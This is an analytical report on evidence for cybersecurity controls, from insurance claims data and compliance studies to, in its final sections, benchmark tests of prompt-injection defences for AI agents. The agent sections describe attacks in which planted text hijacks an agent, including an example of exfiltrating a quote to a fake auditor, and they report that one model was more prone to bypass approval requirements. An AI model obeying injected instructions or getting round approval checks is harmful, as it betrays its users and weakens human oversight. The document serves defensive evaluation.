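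A low score requires confounding in the other direction, such as firms adding controls because they are at high risk or have just been attacked. Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of this in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*. They compared 102 US organisations that suffered ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 similar firms that reported none. In 2018, both groups' security products covered an average of about 1.5 of the five functions in NIST's cybersecurity framework. By 2022, the average had risen to 2.42 for the attacked firms and 1.93 for the others. The 2022 data alone could therefore make broader protection look like a cause of attacks.

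This probably explains the scores below 1, because it is hard to see how MFA on administrator accounts could cause claims. Uneven rollout and attackers finding other ways in seem the most likely explanations for the 1.44. The low ranking is therefore a weak reason for a firm without MFA to delay it, and a better reason for a firm with MFA to check which accounts still lack it. A citation count can't distinguish between those two firms.

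### Six easy controls in Israel

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, is the best attempt to deal with confounding. They used a mandatory official survey of Israeli businesses and analysed 993 firms that knew of a 2017 government directive on cybersecurity. They looked at six controls that are often recommended and relatively easy to adopt: a strong password policy, up-to-date systems, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption.

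In the raw data, firms with all six controls had *more* incidents. To get around this, Gandal and colleagues used a method called instrumental variables. They compared firms that had fully implemented the directive with firms that had not, on the assumption that implementing it affected incidents only through the controls a firm adopted. After adjustment for size, industry and internet use, firms that implemented it were about 15 percentage points more likely to have all six controls and about 6 points less likely to have had an incident. Dividing the second difference by the first gives the estimated effect of the controls:

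−0.058 / 0.154 = −0.38, or 38 percentage points

For large firms with high revenues that use e-commerce and cloud services, this lowers the estimated probability of an incident from 80% to 42%.

The estimate has a standard error of 22 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 81 points to a rise of about 5. The division also multiplies any error by about 6.5. If firms that followed the directive were more careful in other ways, and this alone lowered their incident rate by 2 points, the estimate would overstate the fall by 13 points. But some firms may have followed the directive because they had been attacked, in which case Gandal and colleagues expect the true effect to be larger than their estimate.

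"Incident" here also includes attempted attacks that the firm had to handle, and only about 10% of firms with an incident reported any harm. The result can't be converted into dollars of expected loss.

Even so, this is probably the best field evidence in favour of the coverage ranking. The six controls were popular recommendations, and together they seem to have helped. Woods and Seymour's conclusion that rules mandating specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk seems too strong in light of this study. But Gandal and colleagues draw no conclusions about individual controls and did not compare the six with a cheaper or less popular set, so their study supports using a sensible checklist without showing which items to buy first.

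### Newer claims data

When Marsh repeated its analysis in *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), the top four controls were hardening, endpoint monitoring, logging and training, and incident response planning came fifth. Firms that regularly rehearsed their response were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Marsh suggests that rehearsals lead firms to improve their other controls. Rehearsals could also help firms contain break-ins before they become serious, or firms that are already well run may rehearse more.

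By then, many controls had become too common to help explain why some firms had fewer incidents. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports MFA adoption of 90% to 100%, and the share of firms with a target for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89% in two years. Marsh therefore looked at how firms used their controls. Each additional 25% of computers covered by endpoint monitoring went with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. MFA that resists phishing (tricking people into handing over their login details) went with a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than other MFA.

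The latest insurers' figures again support reducing the attack surface. Coalition found that firms were three to four times more likely to have an incident if the login page for their VPN, which gives staff remote access to the firm's network, was open to the internet. Firms with exposed remote desktop software were three to eight times more likely to have one. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reports that at another insurer, At-Bay, attackers got in through VPNs in 73% of ransomware claims with a known entry point in 2025, up from 38% in 2023. None of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025 started with an email. A ranking based on claims from a few years ago would have given VPNs too little weight, and frameworks that take years to update could have the same problem.

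Some of the insurers' statistics are easy to misread, because the share of victims that had a control is uninformative without the share among other firms. According to FF News, At-Bay warned that endpoint security isn't enough because 60% of the victims of Akira, a ransomware group, had it. But if 91% of all firms had it, as in Marsh's 2025 data, firms without it would have been almost seven times as likely to become victims. The two companies have different clients and may define the control differently, so this figure is only an illustration.

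### What claims data miss

Researchers study what they can measure, and they can most easily measure what they can scan from outside a firm, such as open ports and outdated web servers. Studying internal controls, such as access rules and staff procedures, usually requires a questionnaire. Woods and Seymour warn against reading much into a lack of findings about a control. A coverage ranking has an advantage here because a framework can recommend internal controls that scanners can't detect.

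Firms that want insurance have a reason to describe their security favourably on questionnaires, and a "yes" can cover very different practices. If firms without a control sometimes claim to have it, the "yes" and "no" groups become more alike and the control looks less effective than it is.

Many studies also measure only how often claims happen. Marsh left backups and incident planning out of its 2023 analysis because they mainly affect the size of a loss. Coalition's data suggest that these controls matter. Ransomware attacks that only locked files cost an average of $138,000, while those that also stole data cost $299,000. Backups can restore locked files but can't undo a theft. In another study from the review, firms with backups were no less likely to pay a ransom, but 65% of firms that could recover paid, compared with 84% of those that couldn't. The second result is almost true by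 definition, but together they suggest that backups are of little use until a firm has tested them.

Most of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) argues that more security tools and spending aren't making businesses safer, then promotes Coalition's own form of insurance. Businesses may well have more incidents than five years ago, but attackers have changed too, so the trend can't show that the tools failed. In the industry's defence, Woods and Seymour rightly point out that its studies mostly favour careful maintenance, which is hard to sell, over products.

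### Evidence from insurers of AI agents

No insurer seems to have published claims data showing which safeguards reduce losses from AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists incident data collection as one of eight parts of an insurance system that the industry still has to build. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. That figure counts professionals rather than firms and covers all kinds of AI, so it isn't a loss rate for AI agents.

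At least one insurer does tie its cover to safeguards. AIUC, which insures AI agents, developed the AIUC-1 standard alongside its policies. Its founder, Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often require firms to take certain steps to get certified. An insurer that pays for failures has a good reason to choose safeguards that work, but it may not choose the most effective ones. In Marsh's 2023 analysis, hardening outscored endpoint monitoring, MFA and privileged access management, the three controls that most insurers had stressed before then.

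Strict requirements could also make safeguards harder to evaluate. If an insurer requires every client to have a safeguard, it has no clients without the safeguard for comparison. This is an extreme version of the problem with Marsh's hardening score. An insurer could learn more by introducing a requirement at different times for different clients and recording the cost as well as the claims.

The records will also need more detail. In comments on a report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC proposed that incident records include the source of the failure and the control that prevented or limited the loss. This would help because a normal claims file contains only the attacks that got through. Claims data will also rarely include losses that no policy covers, and Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes insurers adding AI exclusions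 to their policies before the 2026 renewals.

Until such records exist, the findings on backups and patching are the easiest to apply to agents, since the software around an agent needs patches like any other. Giving an agent fewer tools and fewer sources of outside text is a close equivalent of reducing the attack surface. Marsh's 2.92 for privileged access management is encouraging for narrow agent permissions, but it concerns administrator rights on people's computers, so it isn't a usable estimate for agents.

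MFA offers little protection against prompt injection. It can stop a criminal from logging in with a stolen password, but an agent that reads a malicious email is already logged in and may have permission to send money. Claims data also provide almost no evidence on human approval of an agent's actions or filters for injected instructions, and the Israeli survey excluded accidents.

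## Studies of compliance: what happens when rules drive the spending

A company that buys the most-cited safeguards is much like one that buys whatever an auditor asks for, because both use other people's documents to decide what to buy first. Studies of compliance are therefore the closest available evidence on how a coverage ranking works in practice. Most cover US hospitals, which have to follow security rules and disclose breaches.

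### Why firms pay for compliance

Fines are the most obvious reason rules drive spending. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra et al., 2020) mentions an energy company that had to pay $10 million for breaking security rules. Companies that break the payment-card industry's standard can owe $5,000 to $100,000 a month until they fix the problem, and may lose the right to process card payments after a breach. The EU AI Act's fines for breaking its rules on high-risk systems now create similar pressure.

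Customers can also demand compliance. Britain requires suppliers to hold a certificate from its Cyber Essentials scheme for government contracts that involve sensitive or personal information. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, reports that HP required the same certificate from about 600 British suppliers.

Compliance can also protect a firm in court. A 2018 Ohio law shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they implement appropriate controls, such as those in NIST's cybersecurity framework, according to *NISTs Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025). A firm in Ohio therefore has a reason to follow the framework even if it doubts that a particular control works.

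Preparing for audits can take a lot of staff time. One organisation that worked with Stevens and colleagues assigned 10% of its workforce to compliance. The compliance team and several technicians at New York City's cybersecurity agency spent about four months preparing for a 2018 audit. Some organisations do the required work only when an audit is due and then neglect it until the next one. Changes in the law add to the work, as when Colorado replaced its AI act in 2026.

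### Hospitals that spent before they had to

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, compared security spending before a breach with spending in response to one. They studied 2,386 US hospitals over five years, according to Johnson in Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* They used a survival model to estimate how different factors change the hazard, which is the rate at which organisations that have not yet had a security failure go on to have one.

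Proactive spending went with a lower hazard, but the effect was weaker where the law put pressure on the organisation. In a version of the analysis that weights each control by its estimated price, one unit of proactive spending changes the hazard as follows:

Without the law: e^(−0.041) = 0.960, or 4.0% lower  
With the law: e^(−0.041 + 0.032) = 0.991, or 0.9% lower

The law therefore seems to remove more than three-quarters of the benefit of proactive spending. But the 0.032 has a standard error of 0.017, so the true loss could be from almost nothing to the whole benefit. Reactive spending had no clear effect either way. Organisations that spend reactively have already had a failure and may face higher risks in general. Kwon and Johnson corrected for this self-selection, but such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

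Temple University's course summary of the study, *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, suggests that organisations under a mandate may try to satisfy it instead of analysing their own threats. That would be a serious problem for ranking safeguards by coverage. However, the law may also have made everyone buy the basics, leaving less for voluntary spending to prevent.

The same model gives some support to this second reading. For an organisation with no security spending, the law was associated with a 79% lower hazard (e^(−1.550) = 0.212), though other differences between places with and without such laws may explain some of this. The study is still weak evidence against mandates, because its results are consistent with a law that helps the least protected organisations most and adds little for those that already spend a lot.

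### Symbolic adoption

Angst, Block and colleagues got a less encouraging result from a larger sample in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017). They followed over 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and recorded 938 breaches. They measured security investment by counting how many of ten technologies each hospital had, including firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners. They expected hospitals with more of these technologies to have fewer breaches, but those hospitals had more.

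Angst and colleagues explain this partly by symbolic adoption, adopting a practice for appearance or legitimacy without building it into daily work. They compare it to a house with an alarm sticker in the window but no alarm. A hospital might buy an intrusion detection system to satisfy a regulator and never train anyone to use it.

#### How the researchers found the symbolic group

Nobody observed which hospitals adopted security symbolically. Angst and colleagues inferred it in three steps:

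1. They fitted a statistical model with two groups of hospitals, each with its own trend in breach risk over the nine years.
2. The model used each hospital's record of breaches to estimate how likely it was to belong to each group.
3. They tested whether traits that theory links to symbolic adoption predicted membership of the group whose risk rose sharply.

Six of the seven traits matched the researchers' predictions. Hospitals in the group were more likely to be older, smaller, for-profit and faith-based, to belong to smaller health systems, and to be slower to adopt new technology. Teaching hospitals were less likely to be in the group, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

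In the symbolic group, breach risk rose faster over time for adopters with more security technology. In the other group, which Angst and colleagues call substantive adopters, risk rose from 2005 to 2006 and then roughly levelled off. The researchers conclude that security technology takes at least a year to show a benefit. But most of the study's breach records come from a public list that began in 2005, and the study has only 9 breaches for that year, compared with 202 for 2006. Better reporting could therefore explain part of the early rise. More technology didn't significantly reduce breaches even among the substantive adopters.

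#### How much the result shows

The model sorted hospitals by their breach records, so the group with the worse trend had more breaches, as expected. The only evidence that this group adopted security symbolically is the hospitals' traits, which allow other explanations. An old, small hospital may have outdated computers that are hard to protect even if its staff take security seriously.

The symbolic group also seems to be very small. In the model, a symbolic adopter's yearly breach risk by 2013 is about 38 percentage points higher than a substantive adopter's. Only 121 of 5,882 hospitals, or 2.1%, had a recorded breach that year. If the model fits that year reasonably well, the symbolic group can't make up much more than 5% of hospitals (121 / 5,882 / 0.378 = 0.054). Symbolic adoption, as this model defines it, is therefore unlikely to explain most weak security in hospitals.

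Angst and colleagues counted a breach at a health system against every hospital in it, because most of the hospitals used a shared index of patients. The 938 breaches therefore came from fewer separate incidents, which may be why the yearly total fell from 202 in 2006 to 37 in 2007. For-profit hospitals had about 83 times (e^4.42) the odds of being in the symbolic group, other traits being equal. A few breaches at for-profit chains, each counted against every hospital in the chain, could produce a ratio that large.

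This way of counting may also help explain why Angst and colleagues disagree with Kwon and Johnson about whether security spending helps. For 2005 to 2010, Angst and colleagues found 515 breached hospitals, while Kwon and Johnson had found 234.

*Where is IT in Information Security?* offers some independent support for this idea. It covers 260 listed US firms over eight years and finds that spending on security measures may not prevent breaches unless the firm also raises its awareness of threats and countermeasures. Symbolic adoption is therefore a plausible risk, but the hospital data are poor evidence of how common it is or how much harm it causes.

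### Gaps in the rules themselves

A firm that follows a standard perfectly can still be vulnerable if the standard is badly written. Stevens and colleagues read three US standards line by line, for federal tax information, card payments and the electric grid, and asked what would go wrong if an organisation did exactly what each one said. They found 148 problems and asked four compliance experts to assess 49 of them. The experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, called 10 plausible and rejected 3.

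Some of the rules made security worse. The tax standard required staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down. It also let technicians restore a backup without checking whether an attacker had tampered with it. The standard limited people's access to tax data to what they needed, but set no such limit for machines. The researchers rated this gap a low risk in 2020, but it matters more now because an office could follow the rule and still let an AI agent read all its tax records.

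The study did not measure how many breaches, if any, these 148 problems caused. The experts also saw a sample weighted towards the most serious problems, so their 73% confirmation rate may not apply to the rest. But all four had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, which makes the literal reading fairly realistic. The card industry's auditors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, two months before its massive data breach. One case can't show how well certification works in general, but it does show that a certified company can still be breached.

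A small survey of healthcare organisations suggests that looking compliant and being secure can require different practices. *The Impact of Security Practices on Regulatory Compliance and Security Performance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2011) draws on telephone interviews with managers at 250 organisations. Organisations with audit policies, such as regular reviews of how they shared patient data, rated themselves as more compliant but did not report fewer breaches. Policies to prevent breaches were associated with fewer reported breaches, but not with higher self-rated compliance. About 95% of the organisations had prevention policies, so the second finding rests on a comparison with roughly a dozen that did not.

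#### Going beyond the rules

Many organisations know about such gaps and try to fill them. In *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues surveyed 40 security professionals in essential services such as healthcare and finance. Only 10 thought compliance alone gave sufficient baseline security, and 37 said their organisations had gone beyond what they saw as mandatory. Common additions included multi-factor authentication, endpoint monitoring and regular reviews of who had access to which accounts.

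These extra measures often followed an incident, expert advice or a request from an executive, sometimes a non-technical one. Respondents generally liked the measures but complained about poor management, unproven products and too much information. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and measured satisfaction rather than incidents, so the survey can't show that the additions reduced harm. It does suggest that professionals treat a standard as a starting point, which is close to buying the mandatory minimum first and then ranking everything else by harm.

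To do that well, an organisation needs to know what each control achieves. Agrafiotis, Creese and colleagues (2016) looked for this information at Oxford in *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*. They built a model linking controls to an organisation's assets, potential harm and value at risk, and discussed it with security and insurance professionals. They found little scientific evidence of clear ways to measure how well controls work. Many organisations chose controls partly because of regulators, legislation or general worries in their industry, and did not know how to measure the results.

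The Oxford team therefore could not put a value on compliance, and ended with a list of the data needed to do so. The project's sponsor, Novae, would benefit from such data as an insurer, but the evidence was lacking regardless. The researchers also note that most current controls address malicious acts, usually by outsiders, and believe these controls are often inadequate against accidents by insiders. An agent deleting a database by mistake is much more like an insider's accident than an outside attack.

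### Rules that seem to have helped

Mandates look better in studies that separate weak organisations from strong ones. Using data from 243 hospitals, Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, found that compliance improved actual security in hospitals with less mature security operations but had no effect in those with mature ones. This fits the 2014 finding that the law was associated with the largest fall in hazard where organisations spent least.

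An average over all hospitals can hide such a benefit. If compliance prevents 20 breaches a year among weak hospitals and none among strong ones, a study of mostly strong hospitals may find no effect. A company new to AI agents is probably more like the weak hospitals, so a basic checklist may help it more than the average result suggests.

A federal programme that encouraged hospitals to use electronic records provided a natural experiment. Hospitals could attest that they had met the programme's "meaningful use" standards, which included protecting patient data. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that didn't, then compared how breaches changed in each group. This method removes differences between the groups that stay constant over time, but it can still fail if the hospitals that attested were already improving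 faster than the others.

Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but did not improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and later fell. Attestation was not linked to malicious breaches by insiders. Separate results for each type of breach are more useful than a single average, which would hide these differences. Accidents may have risen early because staff were still learning a new system, and companies that introduce agents quickly to meet a deadline may see something similar.

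*How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches* (2019) reports that adopting electronic health records made a breach of patient information about three times as likely. A hospital could therefore meet the security standard and still have more breaches than before, because it had also put its patient files on computers. To measure the standard's effect, researchers have to compare the hospital with another that digitised its records without meeting the standard.

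However, sharing data doesn't always increase risk. Temple University's *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* covers more than 3,000 hospitals from 2010 to 2015. Hospitals that joined a health information exchange became 35% less likely to have a breach and adopted more security applications. The reduction was larger in states with security laws for these exchanges. This is encouraging evidence for rules that apply to a specific connection between organisations, though the exchanges may also have helped in other ways.

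A law's effect can depend on its wording. Many US states require firms to tell people when their data leaks, but some make exceptions for encrypted data. Kesari (2024) finds fewer reports of identity theft in states that closed loopholes in these exceptions. Kesari also expects little further benefit from a federal law that only copies the existing baseline. A tally of citations would count a state law with the loophole the same as one without it.

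### Cyber Essentials

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is a useful test because its designers tried to choose controls that stop real attacks. It requires firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and prompt security updates. The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, says its forerunner investigated attacks on several large organisations and judged that at least one of these five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing.

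The designers of Cyber Essentials received suggestions for many more controls. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains that they asked whether each would make a tangible difference against internet attacks that use publicly known tools. They also considered that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive. This is close to ranking controls by harm reduction, although the designers did not calculate expected losses. Good results for Cyber Essentials would therefore support mandates, but they would be little evidence for choosing controls by how many frameworks cite them.

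#### The 98.5% figure

The 98.5% mentioned earlier comes from Such and colleagues, who examined four small British firms, including a hotel business and a web developer. It is the share of relevant software weaknesses that the five controls would deal with either fully (95 weaknesses, or 69.3%) or partly (40, or 29.2%).

In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would remain exposed until the software or hardware maker released a patch, which the controls don't speed up. The share that the scheme fully handles, 69.3%, is therefore a better headline figure, though even that assumes firms follow the scheme almost perfectly. The study also left out phishing, malicious insiders and targeted attacks. The UK government's evaluation of the scheme nevertheless repeats the result as 99% of internet-based vulnerabilities "mitigated".

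In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 45 breaches and marked the points where a control could have stopped each one. The Cyber Essentials controls could have stopped most of the attacks at an early stage. Once attackers got further in, organisations often needed measures outside the scheme, such as backups, logging and monitoring. This evidence is more convincing than the 98.5% figure because the attackers chose the weaknesses, but the researchers still had to judge in hindsight what a control would have done.

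#### Certified firms and their claims

The NCSC also says that companies with the controls are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. Taken literally, that makes firms without them 12.5 times as likely to claim, while the strongest single control in Marsh's data had a ratio of only 5.58. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, although five controls together can reduce claims more than one. The Record reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, or about 0.6%, held a certificate. These organisations are likely to be unusually careful, or to have large customers that check their security in other ways.

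A large wealth management company asked more than 2,800 partner firms to get the scheme's higher certificate, and the NCSC's website reports around 80% fewer security incidents. Because the company asked its whole network, self-selection is less of a problem here. But the NCSC's summary does not include a comparison group or explain how the company counted incidents.

Bias can also make controls look less effective than they are, as it did among the US firms that bought more security products after ransomware attacks. In the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, organisations that had suffered an incident with a tangible impact were more likely to later improve their adherence to all five controls. Given the 45 breaches and the way its designers chose the controls, Cyber Essentials probably reduces ordinary internet attacks by a worthwhile amount, but neither 92% nor 98.5%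 is a usable estimate of the effect.

### Wrong controls, shallow adoption or more attacks

When a rule seems to achieve little, it may name the wrong controls, firms may implement the right ones superficially, or the firms it covers may face more attacks. These problems need different solutions, but they can look identical in breach records, because:

breaches = attempted attacks × share that succeed

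In an invented example, a firm without a control faces 100 attempts a year, of which 2% succeed. A firm with the control faces 200 attempts, of which 1% succeed. Both have two breaches a year, so the control looks worthless even though it halves the chance that an attack succeeds. If both firms faced 100 attempts, a useless control, or a good one that nobody switched on, would also leave each firm with two breaches.

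#### Wrong controls

This explanation is the easiest to test because researchers can examine the rules directly. Stevens and colleagues found requirements that leave an organisation exposed even when it complies fully, and Kesari's result suggests that changing one provision can change outcomes. This evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that a requirement works because it appears in a standard, though it doesn't show that most required controls are bad.

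For AI agents, a good standard would start from a few specific threats and keep only the controls that substantially reduce them, as the designers of Cyber Essentials tried to do. It should cover the agent's own mistakes as well as attacks, and include recovery measures such as backups. It also needs a way for users to report bad requirements. Stevens and colleagues found no clear process for this, though their own reports led to one change in the card standard. If a standard names the wrong controls, ranking safeguards by coverage will favor those controls.

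#### Shallow adoption

Superficial implementation is much harder to identify from outside. Breach risk in Angst and colleagues' symbolic group may have risen because hospitals failed to use their technology, or because attackers increasingly targeted those hospitals. Researchers would have to check how staff used each control, for example by measuring how many accounts it protected or how quickly someone responded to an alert.

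Human approval of an agent's actions is especially vulnerable to this problem. A company can show an auditor its approval button and a complete log of clicks even if the reviewer approves everything within two seconds. A standard should require evidence that the control works, such as the share of planted unsafe actions that reviewers catch. Unannounced checks would be better than a yearly audit, since some organisations prepare only when they know an audit is coming.

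Shallow adoption is a problem for rankings by harm reduction too. If a company scores human approval assuming that reviewers read each request, and they don't, the score will be far too high. But a company that ranks by harm reduction has more reason to notice the error, because it has to compare its estimate with what happens.

#### More attacks

Angst and colleagues suggest that publicity about advanced security may attract hackers who want to boast, or signal that a hospital has valuable data. They did not test this, but they did check whether earlier breaches led hospitals to buy more technology, and their results barely changed when they varied the timing. That makes it less likely that breaches caused the spending, but it doesn't rule out a lasting difference between hospitals. A hospital with more valuable records might buy more protection and face more attacks every year.

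Marti (2024) finds evidence that hospitals face a higher risk when they use the same technology vendor as other large providers, possibly because criminals can develop one attack and use it against many targets. Marti concludes that minimum security policies and insurance aren't enough to solve this. Companies that run agents on the same few AI models could have the same problem, because a hidden instruction that works against one company's agent may work at thousands of other companies, even if each is fully compliant.

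A standard could require companies to record blocked attacks as well as successful ones. These records would still miss undetected attempts. If attacks on agents increase as agents are used more, limits on payments and permissions become more valuable because they reduce the loss from each successful attack. In that case, a company should also raise its estimate of expected harm instead of concluding that its safeguards have failed.

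## Controlled tests of safeguards on AI agents

Controlled tests avoid the main problem with breach records, which is that the number of attempted attacks is unknown. Researchers launch the attacks themselves, against an agent with simulated tools, so they know the number and can rule it out as the reason results change when they add a safeguard.

### How a test works

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, describes AgentDojo, a typical benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich built. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. Each scenario combines a legitimate user task with an injection task, which is what the attacker wants the agent to do. The attacker's instructions are in material that the agent reads while doing the user's task.

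Du and colleagues illustrate their own safeguard, RATION, with a task of this kind:

1. A user asks the agent to process a request for a quote and email an acknowledgement to a named person.
2. The request contains planted text telling the agent to send the quote to an outside "auditor" and add the auditor to the system.
3. The safeguard blocks the email to the auditor, because the user authorised only one recipient. It also intervenes when the agent makes more changes than such tasks normally need.
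4. The agent gives up on the planted instructions and finishes the user's task.

Across many such runs, researchers measure the attack success rate and task completion, the share of runs in which the agent finishes the user's task.

Tests need to measure both how often attacks succeed and how often the agent completes its task under attack, because a safeguard that switched the agent off would stop every attack but also stop all its work. The two rates don't have to add up to 100%, since an agent can complete its task, such as sending an acknowledgement, and also carry out the attack, such as emailing an auditor. Researchers usually also measure task completion without attacks, which shows how much ordinary work the safeguard prevents.

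### Results for each family

Du and colleagues tested their own defence and 13 existing ones on four benchmarks. The table shows some of the results for two of them, AgentDojo and DTap. DTap is a harder benchmark from 2026 that covers 14 fields of work. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 for AgentDojo and on GPT-5.4 for DTap. The task completion figures are from runs without attacks.

| Safeguard | DTap: attacks succeed | DTap: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeed | AgentDojo: tasks completed |
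|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 38.7% | 80.7% | 62.5% | 86.0% |
| PI Detector (input filter) | 26.3% | 56.3% | 9.0% | 50.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (input filter) | 38.1% | 80.0% | 36.1% | 85.4% |
| CaMeL (separation) | 28.4% | 68.7% | 0.2% | 42.5% |
| Twin Agent (separation) | 20.5% | 62.5% | 0.7% | 51.4% |
| Tool Filter (permissions) | 11.2% | 29.0% | 3.4% | 34.5% |
| Progent (permissions) | 31.1% | 77.1% | 7.1% | 80.9% |
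| AttriGuard (action check) | 26.6% | 70.0% | 2.5% | 78.2% |
| RATION (risk-based access) | 16.5% | 80.4% | 0.0% | 83.6% |

The DTap figures have a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points, but the margin for completed tasks on AgentDojo is 7 to 10 points. Du and colleagues designed RATION, so they had an interest in the outcome. They used the original code for the other defences where it was available, but independent researchers should repeat the comparison.

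**Input filters** look for planted instructions before the agent acts on them. On DTap, Prompt Guard 2 made no clear difference, while PI Detector blocked about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but also a lot of ordinary work. Newer filters seem better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report published with the model in September 2026, describes a coding test with 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, in which the company's filters, called probes, lowered attack success from 9.26% to 2.05%. Anthropic doesn't report how much legitimate work the agent completed with the probes on, so a buyer can't weigh the added protection against any loss of useful work.

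**Model training** is harder to isolate because a new model differs from the old one in many ways. The closest test is to run the same attacks on both. Gray Swan, a security firm, chose 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, covering 37 scenarios. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 6.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 1.0% against Fable 5.1. The best model from another developer had an attack success rate of 9.2%, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. Some of those models may have had different safeguards switched on, but the gap is large enough that changing the model could protect a company more than adding a filter to a weak one. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

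**Separation** keeps the part of the system that reads untrusted text away from the part that can act. It almost eliminated successful attacks on AgentDojo, but CaMeL, one such design, also halved the share of tasks completed. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more, CaMeL completed no ordinary tasks. The design therefore suits jobs with a predictable sequence of steps much better than open-ended work.

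**Narrow permissions** vary in how much they restrict the agent. Tool Filter, which limits the agent's tools, had the lowest attack success on DTap, but the agent then completed only 29% of its ordinary tasks. Restrictions based on the user's request interfered much less with ordinary tasks. In DTap's telecoms tasks, Du and colleagues first switched on only the rules for individual actions, such as a permitted recipient, that they had taken from the request. Attack success fell by 59%, from 42.3% to 17.2%, while task completion fell from 75.5% to 71.8%.

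**Risk-based access control** adds limits on what the agent does over a whole task. In the telecoms tasks, limits on totals, such as the number of emails, lowered attack success to 14.7%, and a list of tools normal for the task lowered it to 6.4%. Thresholds for unusual activity made no further difference there, but lowered attack success on AgentDyn from 5.9% to 1.4%. The full system processed about 1.3 times as much text as an undefended agent, while Progent processed 2.6 times as much.

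Monitoring can stop an attack only if it works fast enough to block an action. AttriGuard reruns parts of a task to check whether an action follows from the user's request or from outside text. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines the probes with an automated check on risky actions. In 110 browser scenarios with 10 attempts each, it reduced successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 29 to zero. Even with no failures in 110 scenarios, an attacker might still be able to break as many as 2.7% of similar scenarios. Testers had also developed the attacks against an older model.

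The evidence for **human approval** is much weaker. None of these tests measured how often real reviewers catch a planted action, and auto mode replaces the reviewer with software. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, was slightly more prone than Claude Opus 5 to bypass approval requirements. Developers should therefore enforce approval in the surrounding software, not just instruct the agent to seek it.

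### Stronger attackers

The attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the agent. CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest of the benchmark's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so they didn't depend on detailed knowledge of the target.

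Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, produced an even larger change. Gray Swan trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios. These are Anthropic's results for three models:

| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Earlier attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
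| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but less safe against the stronger one. With probes, Fable 5.1 is the safest of the three against the stronger attacker. A company that chose its model from the test with the earlier attacker could therefore choose the wrong one.

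The probes' relative effect was stable for two of the models. They stopped 85% of otherwise successful attacks on Opus 5 with the earlier attacker and 80% with the stronger one, and about 78% on Fable 5.1 with both. But on Sonnet 5 their effect fell from 70% to 19%. A company therefore can't assume that the same filter will always stop the same share of attacks.

Anthropic describes the stronger test as highly permissive, because Shade trains on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually know the target less well, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed, so the 90.93% is best treated as a stress-test result rather than a forecast.

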